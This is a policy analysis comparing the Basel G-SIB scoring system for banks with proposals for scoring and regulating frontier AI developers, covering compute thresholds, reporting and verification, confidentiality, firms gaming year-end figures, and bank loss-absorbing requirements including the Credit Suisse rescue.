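A compute threshold can also be either a fixed number or a moving one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many AI models each kind would cover through 2028.

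They started from a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, using 296 models from 2017 to 2023. They then simulated the future in four steps:

1. They projected the world's total computing power for AI, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year in their central case. This combines a detailed outside forecast of 3.4 with the 6.3 they found in the historical data, giving the first figure three times as much weight.
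2. They assigned 40% of that computing power to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. They assumed that the largest model of the year takes somewhere between 5% and 50% of the training total.
4. They divided the training total among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% to models in the next factor of ten. They drew models at random in each size range until they had used up its computing power.

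They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median, with the range that covers the middle 90% of results in parentheses.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ operations | Total above 10²⁶ | Total above 10²⁷ | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
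| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

By the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while a threshold tied to the largest training run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. The first three columns count every model released so far and the last counts only that year's, which exaggerates the contrast. The cumulative medians imply about 22 new models above the EU's threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so the yearly number would still more than double, while the number above the moving threshold would stay about the same.

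The stable count also follows largely from the assumptions. If models near the frontier always get about 90% of the training total, and the largest model's share of that total stays in the same range, the number of models near the frontier can't change much. The actual counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to those four years, every actual count was within the 90% range. This is a fairly easy test, since they built the method with data from the same years and some of the ranges were wide. They also warn that the database leaves out less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low.

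In April 2025, Epoch AI counted 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, six of them released in the previous two months, and Kumar and Manning put the number above 10²⁶ at two. If developers had kept releasing three models a month, the number above 10²⁵ would have reached about 55 by the end of that year, which is above the median forecast but within the forecast range.

A count of models overstates the work for a regulator that supervises companies, because one developer can release several large models a year. The count also differs from the number of models a law covers. For example, some models will never go on sale in the EU, while a company that modifies someone else's model might have duties of its own.

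### When to use a relative rule, a fixed rule or both

A moving threshold keeps a regulator's workload steady and focuses attention on the newest models, whose risks people understand least. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a moving and a fixed threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from its distance to the frontier.

A purely relative rule would be hard to defend for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations can help someone make a biological weapon. If the largest training run later reaches 10²⁸ operations, a threshold set at a tenth of that would exempt new models trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, even though they could give the same help. One company's training run would have relaxed the rules for everyone else. More efficient training makes this worse, because the same number of operations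 then produces a more capable model.

Better defenses can reduce the danger of an old capability. If software companies fix the flaws that an older model can find, the model becomes less useful to an attacker. But a larger model elsewhere doesn't provide those defenses, so a regulator should relax a capability rule only on evidence that the particular danger has fallen.

Fixed rules have the opposite fault, since they cover more companies as the industry grows. Someone has to update them, and the American dispute shows how much can depend on the starting year. According to EconoTimes, Bowman said some of the Federal Reserve's dollar thresholds had not been updated in four decades. An AI law could avoid part of this problem by setting a date for each review and specifying what evidence would justify a change.

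The American rule for banks combines the two approaches by requiring a bank to meet the higher of a relative surcharge and a fixed one. An AI regulator could similarly cover any developer that has a high share of the industry or whose closure would cause more than a set number of customer-days of disruption. E would then stay on the list after A's expansion, because E's customers would need just as long to replace it. If the whole industry quadrupled, D might join the list even though its share had stayed the same.

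The regulator could still use shares to decide which of the covered developers to examine first. For debts, it would do better to compare what a developer owes with how much its lenders can afford to lose. It would still rate dangerous capabilities separately, on an absolute scale.

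## What would AI developers have to report, and to whom?

A score works only if every developer reports the same quantities, defined the same way and for the same date. Banks do this every year on a common form. As of late 2026, AI developers report a fair amount about the dangers of their models but very little about who depends on them.

### The forms behind the bank score

Every bank in the Basel sample fills in the same spreadsheet. Under the Basel Committee's latest instructions, banks report figures from the financial year-end closest to the end of December. For payments, underwriting and trading, they report totals for the twelve months before that date. Banks must generally use the Basel definition of total exposures even if their own country's rules differ.

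The spreadsheet catches simple mistakes. A bank that enters a zero must confirm that it does none of that business, and a bank that leaves a required cell blank or types "none" gets an error message. For some harder items, the Committee accepts a bank's best effort, but the bank must label and explain any estimates. If a bank doesn't supply its figures, the national supervisor must estimate them from public information, so a bank can't avoid being scored by refusing to answer.

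Banks send the spreadsheet to their national supervisors, who check it and pass it on. The Basel Committee reviews the data from June to August. It approved the 2025 results on October 2 (Basel Committee, 2025), and the list came out in November.

Each bank must publish its 13 indicators within four months of its year-end, and they must match the figures in the spreadsheet. The raw answers, which break each indicator into many smaller items, stay confidential, and only a small working group sees them with the banks' names attached.

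Large American banks also file the Systemic Risk Report, or FR Y-15, every quarter. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Systemic Risk Report* (2022), banks with at least $100 billion in assets must submit it within 50 days of the end of a quarter, or 65 days for the quarter ending in December. Software checks the arithmetic, and the bank keeps a signed paper copy for three years. The Federal Reserve estimated that the banks together spend 84,240 hours a year on the form, roughly the work of 42 full-time employees.

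Anyone can download individual banks' answers from the *FR Y-15 Snapshots Reports* page of the FFIEC, a council of American bank regulators. To keep an item secret, a bank must show that the item is commercial or financial information it actually treats as private. The Federal Reserve also allowed temporary secrecy for four items about short-term funding, which show how easily a bank could run out of cash.

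This system took years to build. The Basel Committee has published a template for every year since the end of 2012, and the instructions grew from 29 pages to 65 over the next ten years. The FR Y-15 also started with figures for the end of 2012 and became quarterly in June 2016, according to the Federal Reserve's *FR Y-15 Systemic Risk Report* page. Adding even one indicator can be slow. Trading volume entered the score more than three years after the Committee decided to add it. Bank regulators could also build on the detailed accounts that banks already filed, and some answers on the FR Y-15 come from those reports.

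### What AI developers report now

The European Union asks developers to report the most. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations. It must also keep technical documentation, including the model's training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The EU's code of practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. It adds a standard documentation form, a safety report for each of the most capable models, and deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents.

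In California, developers covered by SB 53 must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours once it takes effect in January.

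Federal reporting is mostly voluntary. Mehta notes that the two Commerce Department bodies best placed to receive AI incident reports cannot require them. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

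The United States once came closer to requiring the kind of reporting form that banks file. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report to the Commerce Department their largest training runs and the size and location of their big computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The FRONTIER Act would bring back some mandatory federal reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says large developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce and publish a redacted version of their yearly audit. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

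These rules mainly cover dangerous abilities and accidents. A developer could follow all of them without telling a regulator how many hospitals would have to stop work if its models disappeared. The table compares what developers report with the indicators suggested earlier for a hypothetical AI score.

| What the hypothetical score would need | Closest existing source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
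| Training compute | EU documentation, on request | A figure for the public or for American regulators |
| Computing power that serves customers | Supply contracts that companies announce | The split between serving customers and training |
| Active users | Company announcements | A common definition and date |
| Products that would stop without the model | Contract registers at EU banks and insurers | Almost every other industry |
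| Debts and purchase commitments | Share-sale documents, such as Anthropic's | Developers that have not sold shares to the public |
| Time to switch to another developer | No regular report | Any comparable figures |
| Agents' access to customers' systems | Incident reports, after something goes wrong | Regular counts |
| Users and customers abroad | Scattered regional figures | A breakdown by country |
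| Dangerous capability | Safety reports under EU and California rules | Common tests and a common scale |

Compute is the strangest gap, because the American laws depend on whether a model passed 10²⁶ operations, yet each company works out its own figure and does not have to publish it. Developers could easily report this figure, since they know roughly how much compute they used. They could also count their active users once a regulator defines "active".

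Dependence is harder for developers to report because their customers often know more about it. A regulator would therefore need a second form for customers in critical industries, similar to the registers that EU financial firms keep. It could also follow Basel's treatment of difficult items, requiring compute and user counts from the start but accepting labelled estimates of switching time for the first few years.

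### How OpenAI's revenue fell by $20 billion on paper

Even a familiar figure such as annualized revenue can mislead if the reporting form doesn't define it. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. On October 8, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion, although OpenAI had not lost any customers in between.

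The difference came from sales through cloud companies. Anthropic counts these in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Mills reports that both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer.

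Futurum Group estimates that OpenAI keeps about 20 cents of each dollar customers spend through partners. If that rate applied to all such sales, customers would be spending about $25 billion a year through partners, of which OpenAI would record $5 billion. Other sales would bring in another $45 billion. OpenAI's annual revenue would then be roughly $50 billion if it counted only its share of partner sales, or $70 billion if it counted everything customers spent through partners.

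The choice could reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival has $60 billion of revenue under the full method and all other developers together have $70 billion (both figures are invented).

| How OpenAI counts partner sales | OpenAI's revenue | Industry total | OpenAI's share | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | $70 billion | $200 billion | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| Own cut only | $50 billion | $180 billion | 27.8% | 33.3% |

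If revenue made up a fifth of a hypothetical score, OpenAI would get 700 points from it under the first method and 556 under the second. The rival would gain 67 points just because OpenAI had changed its accounting.

The full amount measures dependence better, since a customer relies on the model just as much no matter who sends the bill. But if the cloud company is also in the sample, the form has to prevent double counting. Suppose the cloud company keeps $30 of a $100 sale. If the developer reports $100 and the cloud company reports $30, the industry total includes $130.

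"Annualized" figures are a problem too. They project sales from a recent period, such as a month, over a full year. If a company's monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion in January to $4 billion in December, its annualized revenue in December is $48 billion, but it earned only $30 billion that year. The Basel rule of adding up the previous twelve months would avoid this, although it would understate how much customers now use a fast-growing developer.

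### What Anthropic kept out of METR's assessment

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A rival could use figures on computing capacity to guess when a new model will be ready. A list of hospitals that couldn't work without a particular model would help an attacker choose a target. Employees may also stop investigating or writing down problems if their employer would have to publish them.

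A recent assessment shows how secrecy can limit what the public learns. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it extensive private data in return for the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was trying to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

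That reason is plausible, and it is partly about safety, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to prepare. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they can't check it because it is redacted.

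Private access still allowed METR to find things that the public couldn't. METR read an unpublished version of Anthropic's August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

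Redactions don't always remove so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

A bank's answers on the FR Y-15 are public unless the bank can justify keeping them secret. That rule would suit most of the data in an AI score, because a rival can't learn how to build a better model from a count of customers. It would work less well for evidence about research methods, because a mistaken disclosure can't be undone.

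Publication lets outsiders find errors, as Benoit and colleagues did when they used banks' published figures to show that some categories had more influence than others. Publication also lets customers and lenders act on what they learn. A hospital that discovers how many others rely on its AI supplier might decide to test a backup.

A regulator could publish totals and withhold the details, as the Basel Committee does, but this protects confidential figures less when there are only a few companies. Suppose three developers have 10 gigawatts of computing power between them, and the regulator publishes only that total. A developer with 4 gigawatts can work out that its two rivals have 6 together. If one of them has announced that it has 2.5, the other must have 3.5. The regulator could reduce the problem by publishing ranges, or by waiting until the figures are less useful to competitors.

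### Who should receive the reports

The obvious recipient is a government agency, since it can require answers and punish false ones. But a government could also misuse what it collects. In 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and later barred foreigners from using two of them. It didn't need reports from developers to take either step, but in a future dispute, officials with a confidential list of a developer's most dependent customers would know whom to pressure. They could also leak the developer's plans to a competitor they preferred.

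Some current proposals might make developers more hesitant to report a weakness, because the officials receiving the report would have colleagues who could shut down the developers' models. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, handle the legal intake of reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation handle the technical work. Both are part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would put its new Under Secretary in the same department.

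The bill gives developers some protection. The Secretary of Commerce would be the only federal official who could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to follow a set procedure. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would have to justify an order if the developer asked for a hearing. The government could still act on other grounds, such as export controls.

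Separating the two kinds of report might work better. Developers should report a stolen model directly to people who can act on it. Yearly figures on customers and switching times are less urgent, so they could go to a statistical office that is legally barred from sharing individual companies' answers with enforcement agencies. This protection would still depend on the government obeying the law.

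Developers could also report to a private body such as METR, which sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR 2026). For the most sensitive work, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are dealing with, and they use code names. METR can't ban a product or investigate a customer, so developers have less to fear from it. But it also can't make a developer cooperate, so the company with the most to hide could refuse.

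Other countries would want the figures too. Mehta proposes that each country collect its own reports on a shared form, as bank supervisors do. But the leading developers are in the United States, so many governments would depend on the US government to pass on the data. If it refused, they could still ask their own hospitals and banks which models they use, and estimate the rest from public information.

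### Checking what developers report

The next table sketches a hypothetical reporting form. For each item, it lists someone other than the developer to check the entry, because the form would be of little use if developers could enter whatever they liked.

| Item on the hypothetical form | Who could check it | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The data center's owner | A range |
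| Active users | An auditor who can inspect the developer's logs | The number |
| Critical products that rely on its models | The customers, from their own records | A count, without names |
| Debts and purchase commitments | A financial auditor | The total |
| Switching time | Customers who practice switching | The typical time in each industry |
| Dangerous capability | Testers with full access to the model | A rating, without the methods |

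Cloud companies could confirm two of the hardest numbers, the computing power a developer rented and the sales it made through them. But cloud companies aren't always independent of developers. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, and Google trains models in its own data centers, so Google would be confirming its own figures. A bill alone also doesn't show how much of the computing power went to training.

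A regulator could compare developers' reports with banks' registers to find discrepancies to investigate. Suppose a developer reports that 400 banks use its models, but 520 banks list the developer in their registers. The missing 120 may have bought access through a cloud company, or the developer may have left them out.

Outside auditors could examine the rest. The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to be audited at least twice a year and to give licensed auditors access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The FRONTIER Act would similarly give outside verifiers access to the largest developers' unredacted material. Because each developer would choose and hire its own verifier, the bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

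How much safety testers can see matters as much as how many hours they spend testing. Mehta suggests counting their hours in full only if they can inspect the model's weights and internal workings. If they can only send it questions, as an ordinary customer would, each hour counts as a fifth of an hour. A developer that bought 1,000 hours of such testing would get credit for 200, before any further discount for testers who weren't independent. The numbers are only illustrative, but counting hours this way would give developers a reason to allow testers fuller access.

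## Do scored firms reduce their risk, or only their score?

An auditor can catch a developer that reports a false number, but it is harder to deal with one whose number is true only on the day it is measured. Many banks cut back part of their business in late December, when regulators measure it, and build it up again in the new year. Banks on the G-SIB list have also made some lasting changes, though it is hard to tell how much the score contributed to them.

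### Year-end cuts by banks near a threshold

The best evidence comes from a 2024 study by Naylor, Corrias and Welz. *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* compares each bank's derivatives holdings at year-end with its holdings three months earlier and three months later. It uses confidential quarterly data from 2010 to mid-2022 for 70 banks, which together held about 97% of the world's privately negotiated derivatives.

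The table shows the average cut since 2016, when the surcharges began to phase in. Each row is a subset of the one above. Countries can also set a surcharge for banks that matter mainly at home, and a bank subject to both has to meet only the higher one.

| Banks | Number | Average year-end cut |
|---|---|---|
| All banks in the study | 70 | 9% |
| Those with large trading businesses | 36 | 14% |
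| Those whose G-SIB surcharge is at least as high as their domestic one | 17 | 18% |
| Those usually just below a bucket threshold | 10 | 22% |

Some of the year-end reduction might be unrelated to the score, since customers trade less over the holidays and other rules also use year-end figures. Naylor and colleagues therefore compared 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a threshold with the other 55. Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the banks near a threshold cut more, by over 20% in 2019, while the others continued as before.

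After adjusting for size, type of business, capital and country, the difference was 8 percentage points. The 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives in mid-2022, so 8% of that is about €28 trillion, roughly half the total year-end fall.

The comparison is convincing because a bank's distance from a threshold is largely a matter of chance, and it is hard to think of another rule that, starting in 2016, would have affected only the banks just below a threshold. But the yearly differences were statistically significant only from 2017 to 2019, and the results for repos were weaker.

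The €28 trillion may also be too high. If a bank holds 100 in September, 90 in December and 100 in March, the formula printed in the paper gives a cut of 20%, when the real cut is 10%. If the calculations followed that formula, the effect would be about €14 trillion. The score would still explain about half of the year-end fall, because the effect and the total fall would both be halved.

Cutting derivatives lowers a bank's score only slightly. A bank with 6% of the world total scores 600 points on the derivatives indicator, which makes up a fifteenth of the final score. If it cuts its holdings by 20%, its final score falls by about 8 points. That doesn't change the capital requirement for a bank in the middle of a bucket, but it can reduce the requirement by billions of euros for a bank that would otherwise score just above the threshold for a higher bucket.

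Banks just above a threshold seem to cut their scores less than banks just below it. Naylor and colleagues suggest that the banks just above expect supervisors to put them back in the higher bucket if their scores fall below the threshold.

The scores are less bunched than the cuts. Of the 24 banks in the study that had ever been G-SIBs, 11 usually scored within 40 points below a threshold. Most buckets are 100 points wide, so about 10 would fall in that range by chance.

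### Who gains and who loses

Garcia and colleagues (2023), whose results Naylor and colleagues summarize, recalculated EU banks' scores with figures from the neighboring quarters. They estimated that between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements than they otherwise would have, and three of those stayed off the list.

The most detailed European evidence comes from Bassi and colleagues (2023), who tracked repos day by day in research published by the European Central Bank. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold cut the repos that count toward their score but kept up those that don't. G-SIBs further from a threshold kept up both. This pattern strongly suggests window dressing, but the study had only six G-SIBs, three in each group.

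The American rules also give banks an opportunity to lower their scores by shrinking late in the year, because the second score, which usually sets the surcharge, uses only fourth-quarter figures. Berry and colleagues (2021) found that in the United States, G-SIBs shrank more at year-end than other banks, and that the gap had widened since 2016. This comparison is weaker than one based on thresholds, because G-SIBs differ from other banks in many ways. *Time for a (proper) G-Sib speeding ticket*, an opinion article on the news site Risk.net, describes banks that grow for three quarters and then shrink as year-end approaches. The Financial Services Forum disputes the evidence of window dressing.

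When banks make these cuts, customers may find it harder to borrow or trade in the last days of December, and markets become more volatile. The cuts also raise the scores of banks that don't window-dress, because scores are shares of a total.

### Lasting changes at the largest banks

Evidence from lending is more encouraging. *The Impact of G-SIB Identification on Bank Lending* (Behn and Schramm, 2021) compared syndicated loans, which several banks make together, by G-SIBs and other banks before and after the reforms. G-SIBs did not lend less overall, but they moved toward safer borrowers.

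*GSIB Surcharges and Bank Lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2021) used loan records from American banks and found that G-SIBs facing higher surcharges lent less to companies than other banks did. The companies borrowed about as much as before in total because they switched to other lenders.

Violon, Durant and Toader (2020) compared designated banks with other large banks and found that the designated ones slowed the growth of their balance sheets. They found no clear harm to lending.

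These are real changes, but banks probably didn't make all of them to lower their scores. The score gives no credit for safer borrowers, so higher capital requirements and closer supervision are more likely reasons for the shift to safer borrowers. The American result is closer to what the Basel Committee wanted, since the failure of a G-SIB does less damage if some of its customers have already moved elsewhere. Still, G-SIBs faced several new rules at about the same time, and none of these studies can cleanly separate the effect of the score from the effects of the other rules.

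### Averaging over the year

The obvious remedy is to measure banks on more than one day. Suppose a bank normally holds 100 units of something and cuts its holding to 80 for a week. The table shows what a regulator would record if the bank did this only at the end of December, or at the end of every quarter.

| What the regulator records | Cut in December only | Cut every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 80 | 80 |
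| Average of quarter-ends | 95 | 80 |
| Average of month-ends | 98.3 | 93.3 |
| Average of all days | 99.6 | 98.5 |

Averaging quarter-end figures would not stop a determined bank from lowering its score, because it could cut its activity before every quarter-end. This is plausible, since Bassi and colleagues found that EU banks' repos fell by around 12.5% in the days before an ordinary quarter-end and by 25% at year-end.

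In March 2024 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision asked for comments on averaging banks' figures over the year, and said it saw benefits in using daily figures. Banks would still report once a year, but would send only the average, not each day's value. Payments, underwriting and trading volume would not change, because they already cover the whole year. The Committee would consider less frequent averages for figures that are hard to calculate daily, such as Level 3 assets, but it warned that banks might then concentrate their window dressing on those figures.

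Some evidence that daily averaging works comes from a different rule, the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. EU banks could calculate it from quarter-end positions, while some other countries required daily averages. Aldasoro and colleagues (2022), also summarized by Naylor and colleagues, found that EU banks pulled out of repo markets at quarter-end much more than banks elsewhere.

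The International Banking Federation (2024) opposed both daily and monthly averaging, arguing that the operational burden and cost outweighed the benefits. Cost is a fair concern for smaller banks in the sample, and the Committee had suggested that these banks could average less often.

The Basel Committee had proposed to start using averages in January 2027, after a trial year in which banks would report both average and year-end figures. It published its final amendments in October 2026, too late to affect that November's list, which still used year-end figures. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal, which is not yet final, also includes averaging, according to Onepoint's *Basel III Endgame*.

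Averaging would help with AI developers too, but it has a bigger drawback for them. If a developer's users rise steadily from 100 million to 200 million over a year, the daily average is 150 million, a quarter below the year-end figure. Mehta would shorten the window to between a few weeks and a few quarters, and would let a dangerous result on a capability test trigger tighter controls immediately. That seems sensible, because averaging doesn't change what a model can already do.

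### Which AI figures would be cheap to move

An AI developer might lower some of its figures without giving up anything, whereas a bank that sells derivatives in December at least gives up some business.

If a law covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research, for example, a developer that spends $1.6 billion could divide the work between two affiliates that spend $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can treat companies under common control as one. This works for subsidiaries, and Basel does much the same by scoring whole banking groups. That rule would be harder to apply to a research company that the developer funds and depends on but does not control.

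Training compute offers more possibilities. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four kinds of technique that can make a model more capable without a matching increase in the compute that a law counts:

- Fine-tuning, if the law leaves it out.
- Reusing an existing model to train a new one. In distillation, for example, a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers.
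- Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again.
- Letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers.

Developers use all of these methods for ordinary commercial reasons, so a regulator couldn't treat them as signs of evasion. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead adjust the compute count. They estimate that reuse can save up to about 90% of training compute. Under their proposal, a reused model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations could count as 2 × 10²⁶, which is above the American threshold. They admit that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings, so a developer would have good grounds to dispute a particular adjustment.

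As with o1-mini, a small distilled model wouldn't exempt a company that has another model over the threshold. The loophole matters more when every model involved is below the threshold, or when the large model belongs to someone else.

Timing is less useful for lowering a score based on training compute, because a model's total doesn't reset at the end of the year. A developer that postpones a training run from December to January delays its duties by a few weeks, but also delays its product by about as long. Timing would matter more for an indicator such as computing power in use on December 31.

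A developer may easily be able to lower its reported revenue without reducing the use of its models. Suppose it sells $600 million a year directly, which is above California's $500 million threshold. It moves $150 million of those sales to a cloud company and records only its own 20% cut. Its revenue falls to $480 million, though its models have just as many users. The developer gives up $120 million, but the cloud company may take over the cost of running the models. Counting partner sales in full would keep the developer's revenue at $600 million.

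Time to switch is different because the easiest honest way for a developer to lower it is to help customers prepare a backup, which is what a regulator would want. But if the figure came from a questionnaire, the developer could encourage customers to give optimistic answers, which is another reason to make customers practice switching.

All of this concerns what developers could do. Pistillo and Villalobos don't show that any developer has used these techniques to avoid a law, and most of the laws are too new for a study like the one on banks.

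### Is a composite harder to game than one number?

A composite score is usually harder to manipulate than a single indicator, because each indicator has a limited weight. In the hypothetical AI industry, developer E has 2,200 points. Suppose the cutoff were 1,950. If E reported half of its real size, its share of the size category would fall from 25% to 14.3%, but its composite score would be 1,986, so it would still be covered. If the regulator used only revenue, E could halve its reported revenue and drop from 3,200 points to 1,905, below the cutoff.

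A firm will start with whatever is cheapest to change, which for a bank may be its Level 3 assets. But selling them can lower its score only so much. A bank with 300 points for Level 3 assets could sell all of them and lose only 20 points from its final score.

This protection fails when a single action lowers several indicators. Suppose E starts selling through a partner and stops counting those customers as its own, which halves its reported amounts for size, interconnectedness and cross-border activity. Its hypothetical score falls to about 1,630, even though nothing has changed for the people who use its models. A regulator should therefore take some of the indicators from sources other than the developer's customer records. If some came from the registers that banks and hospitals keep, E couldn't lower them by billing customers through a partner.

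How a law combines its tests can matter more than how many it has. California counts a company as a large developer only if it exceeds both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a company can avoid the designation by getting under whichever is easier. DORA's five tests have the same weakness. If exceeding any one threshold were enough, a developer would have to get under all of them, which would make the rule hard to evade but would also cover more companies that pose little danger. A rule that averages the measures falls between these two.

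Smaller steps would also help. If the surcharge rose by 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of score, instead of 0.5 for every 100, a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would lower its capital requirement by €1 billion, rather than €5 billion, by staying below a threshold. It would have more thresholds to watch, but less reason to disrupt its business to stay below any of them.

Even a real reduction in risk can hurt people. A developer that wanted a lower cross-border score could withdraw from countries where it earns little, and users there may have the fewest alternatives. A regulator could require notice before a developer leaves a country, and delay any reduction in its duties until customers there have had time to switch.

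## What could a high score require of an AI developer?

A high score brings duties, so firms have a reason to lower their scores. For a G-SIB, these duties are extra capital, loss-absorbing debt, planning for failure and closer supervision. No law ties duties to a composite score for AI developers. A bank duty would be worth copying only if an equivalent measure could serve the same purpose at an AI developer.

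### What the bank requirements do

The surcharge makes a bank's shareholders absorb more of any loss, and it makes it more expensive to be systemically important. Total loss-absorbing capacity, or TLAC, matters once the shareholders' money has run out. It combines capital with debt that regulators can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails, a step called bail-in. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $5 of capital and $95 of debts, $12 of which are bail-in bonds. If the bank loses $6, regulators wipe out the shareholders and give the bondholders new shares in place of their bonds. The bank now has $94 of assets, $83 of debts and $11 of capital, so it can reopen. The bondholders have swapped a $12 claim for shares with a book value of $11, and the depositors have lost nothing.

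The FSB (2015) standard required a G-SIB's TLAC to reach 16% of its risk-weighted assets and 6% of its total exposures by 2019, and 18% and 6.75% by 2022. Banks from emerging economies have until 2028 at the latest to reach the higher figures. The debt generally has to be long-term, so that its holders can't demand their money back just as the bank gets into trouble (FSB (2015)).

The surcharge comes on top of TLAC, according to JD Supra. A bank in bucket 2 with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs €220 billion in all: €180 billion of TLAC, €25 billion for the ordinary capital buffer and €15 billion for the surcharge.

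A living will is a plan for winding down or restructuring a bank without disorder. It covers questions such as which legal entity regulators would take over, how they would value the bank, and how it would keep making payments. Regulators from the main countries where the bank operates meet in a crisis management group to prepare and test the plan.

Banks have become stronger since these rules were introduced. Advisor.ca's *Banking reforms have worked, FSB finds* reported that G-SIBs' capital ratios had doubled since 2011. The FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk without serious side effects, though gaps remained. Mendonca and Baily (2026) count the sharp fall in American bank failures as proof that the rules work. The fall is weak evidence for TLAC, because TLAC applies only to G-SIBs and failures would have fallen anyway as the 2008 crisis ended.

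### Why Switzerland didn't use its plan for Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was the first G-SIB to fail with all of these rules in place. Its capital was still above the required level when it failed in March 2023, but it was in trouble because customers were leaving. In early October 2022, they withdrew up to CHF 12–15 billion a day, according to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). At that pace, the CHF 230 billion of easily sold assets it held in September would have lasted less than three weeks.

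The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had spent months preparing a bail-in with foreign authorities and had nearly finished the documents by Saturday, March 18. A full bail-in would have converted more than CHF 50 billion of debt, and Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with capital worth about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what the rules required.

Instead, the government arranged for UBS to buy the bank. The Swiss National Bank offered two credit lines of up to CHF 100 billion each, one of them with a government guarantee. The government also agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. Taxpayers carried a large risk for several months but lost nothing in the end, because Credit Suisse repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August.

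Several American banks had failed days earlier, and the Swiss authorities thought a merger would calm markets better than a bail-in. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter also did not want Switzerland to be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). A bail-in raised legal doubts too, because it turns bonds into shares, which counts as a sale under American securities law. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission thought a bank would struggle to prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend.

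The FSB argues that the episode supports its framework, because the Swiss had a workable alternative and FINMA would have used it if the merger talks had failed. That is partly convincing, since planning had cut the time FINMA needed to carry out a bail-in to five days, while American regulators had little planning information when Silicon Valley Bank failed the same month. But the FSB was reviewing its own rules, and creditors have little reason to expect losses from a plan that a government won't use when it has another option.

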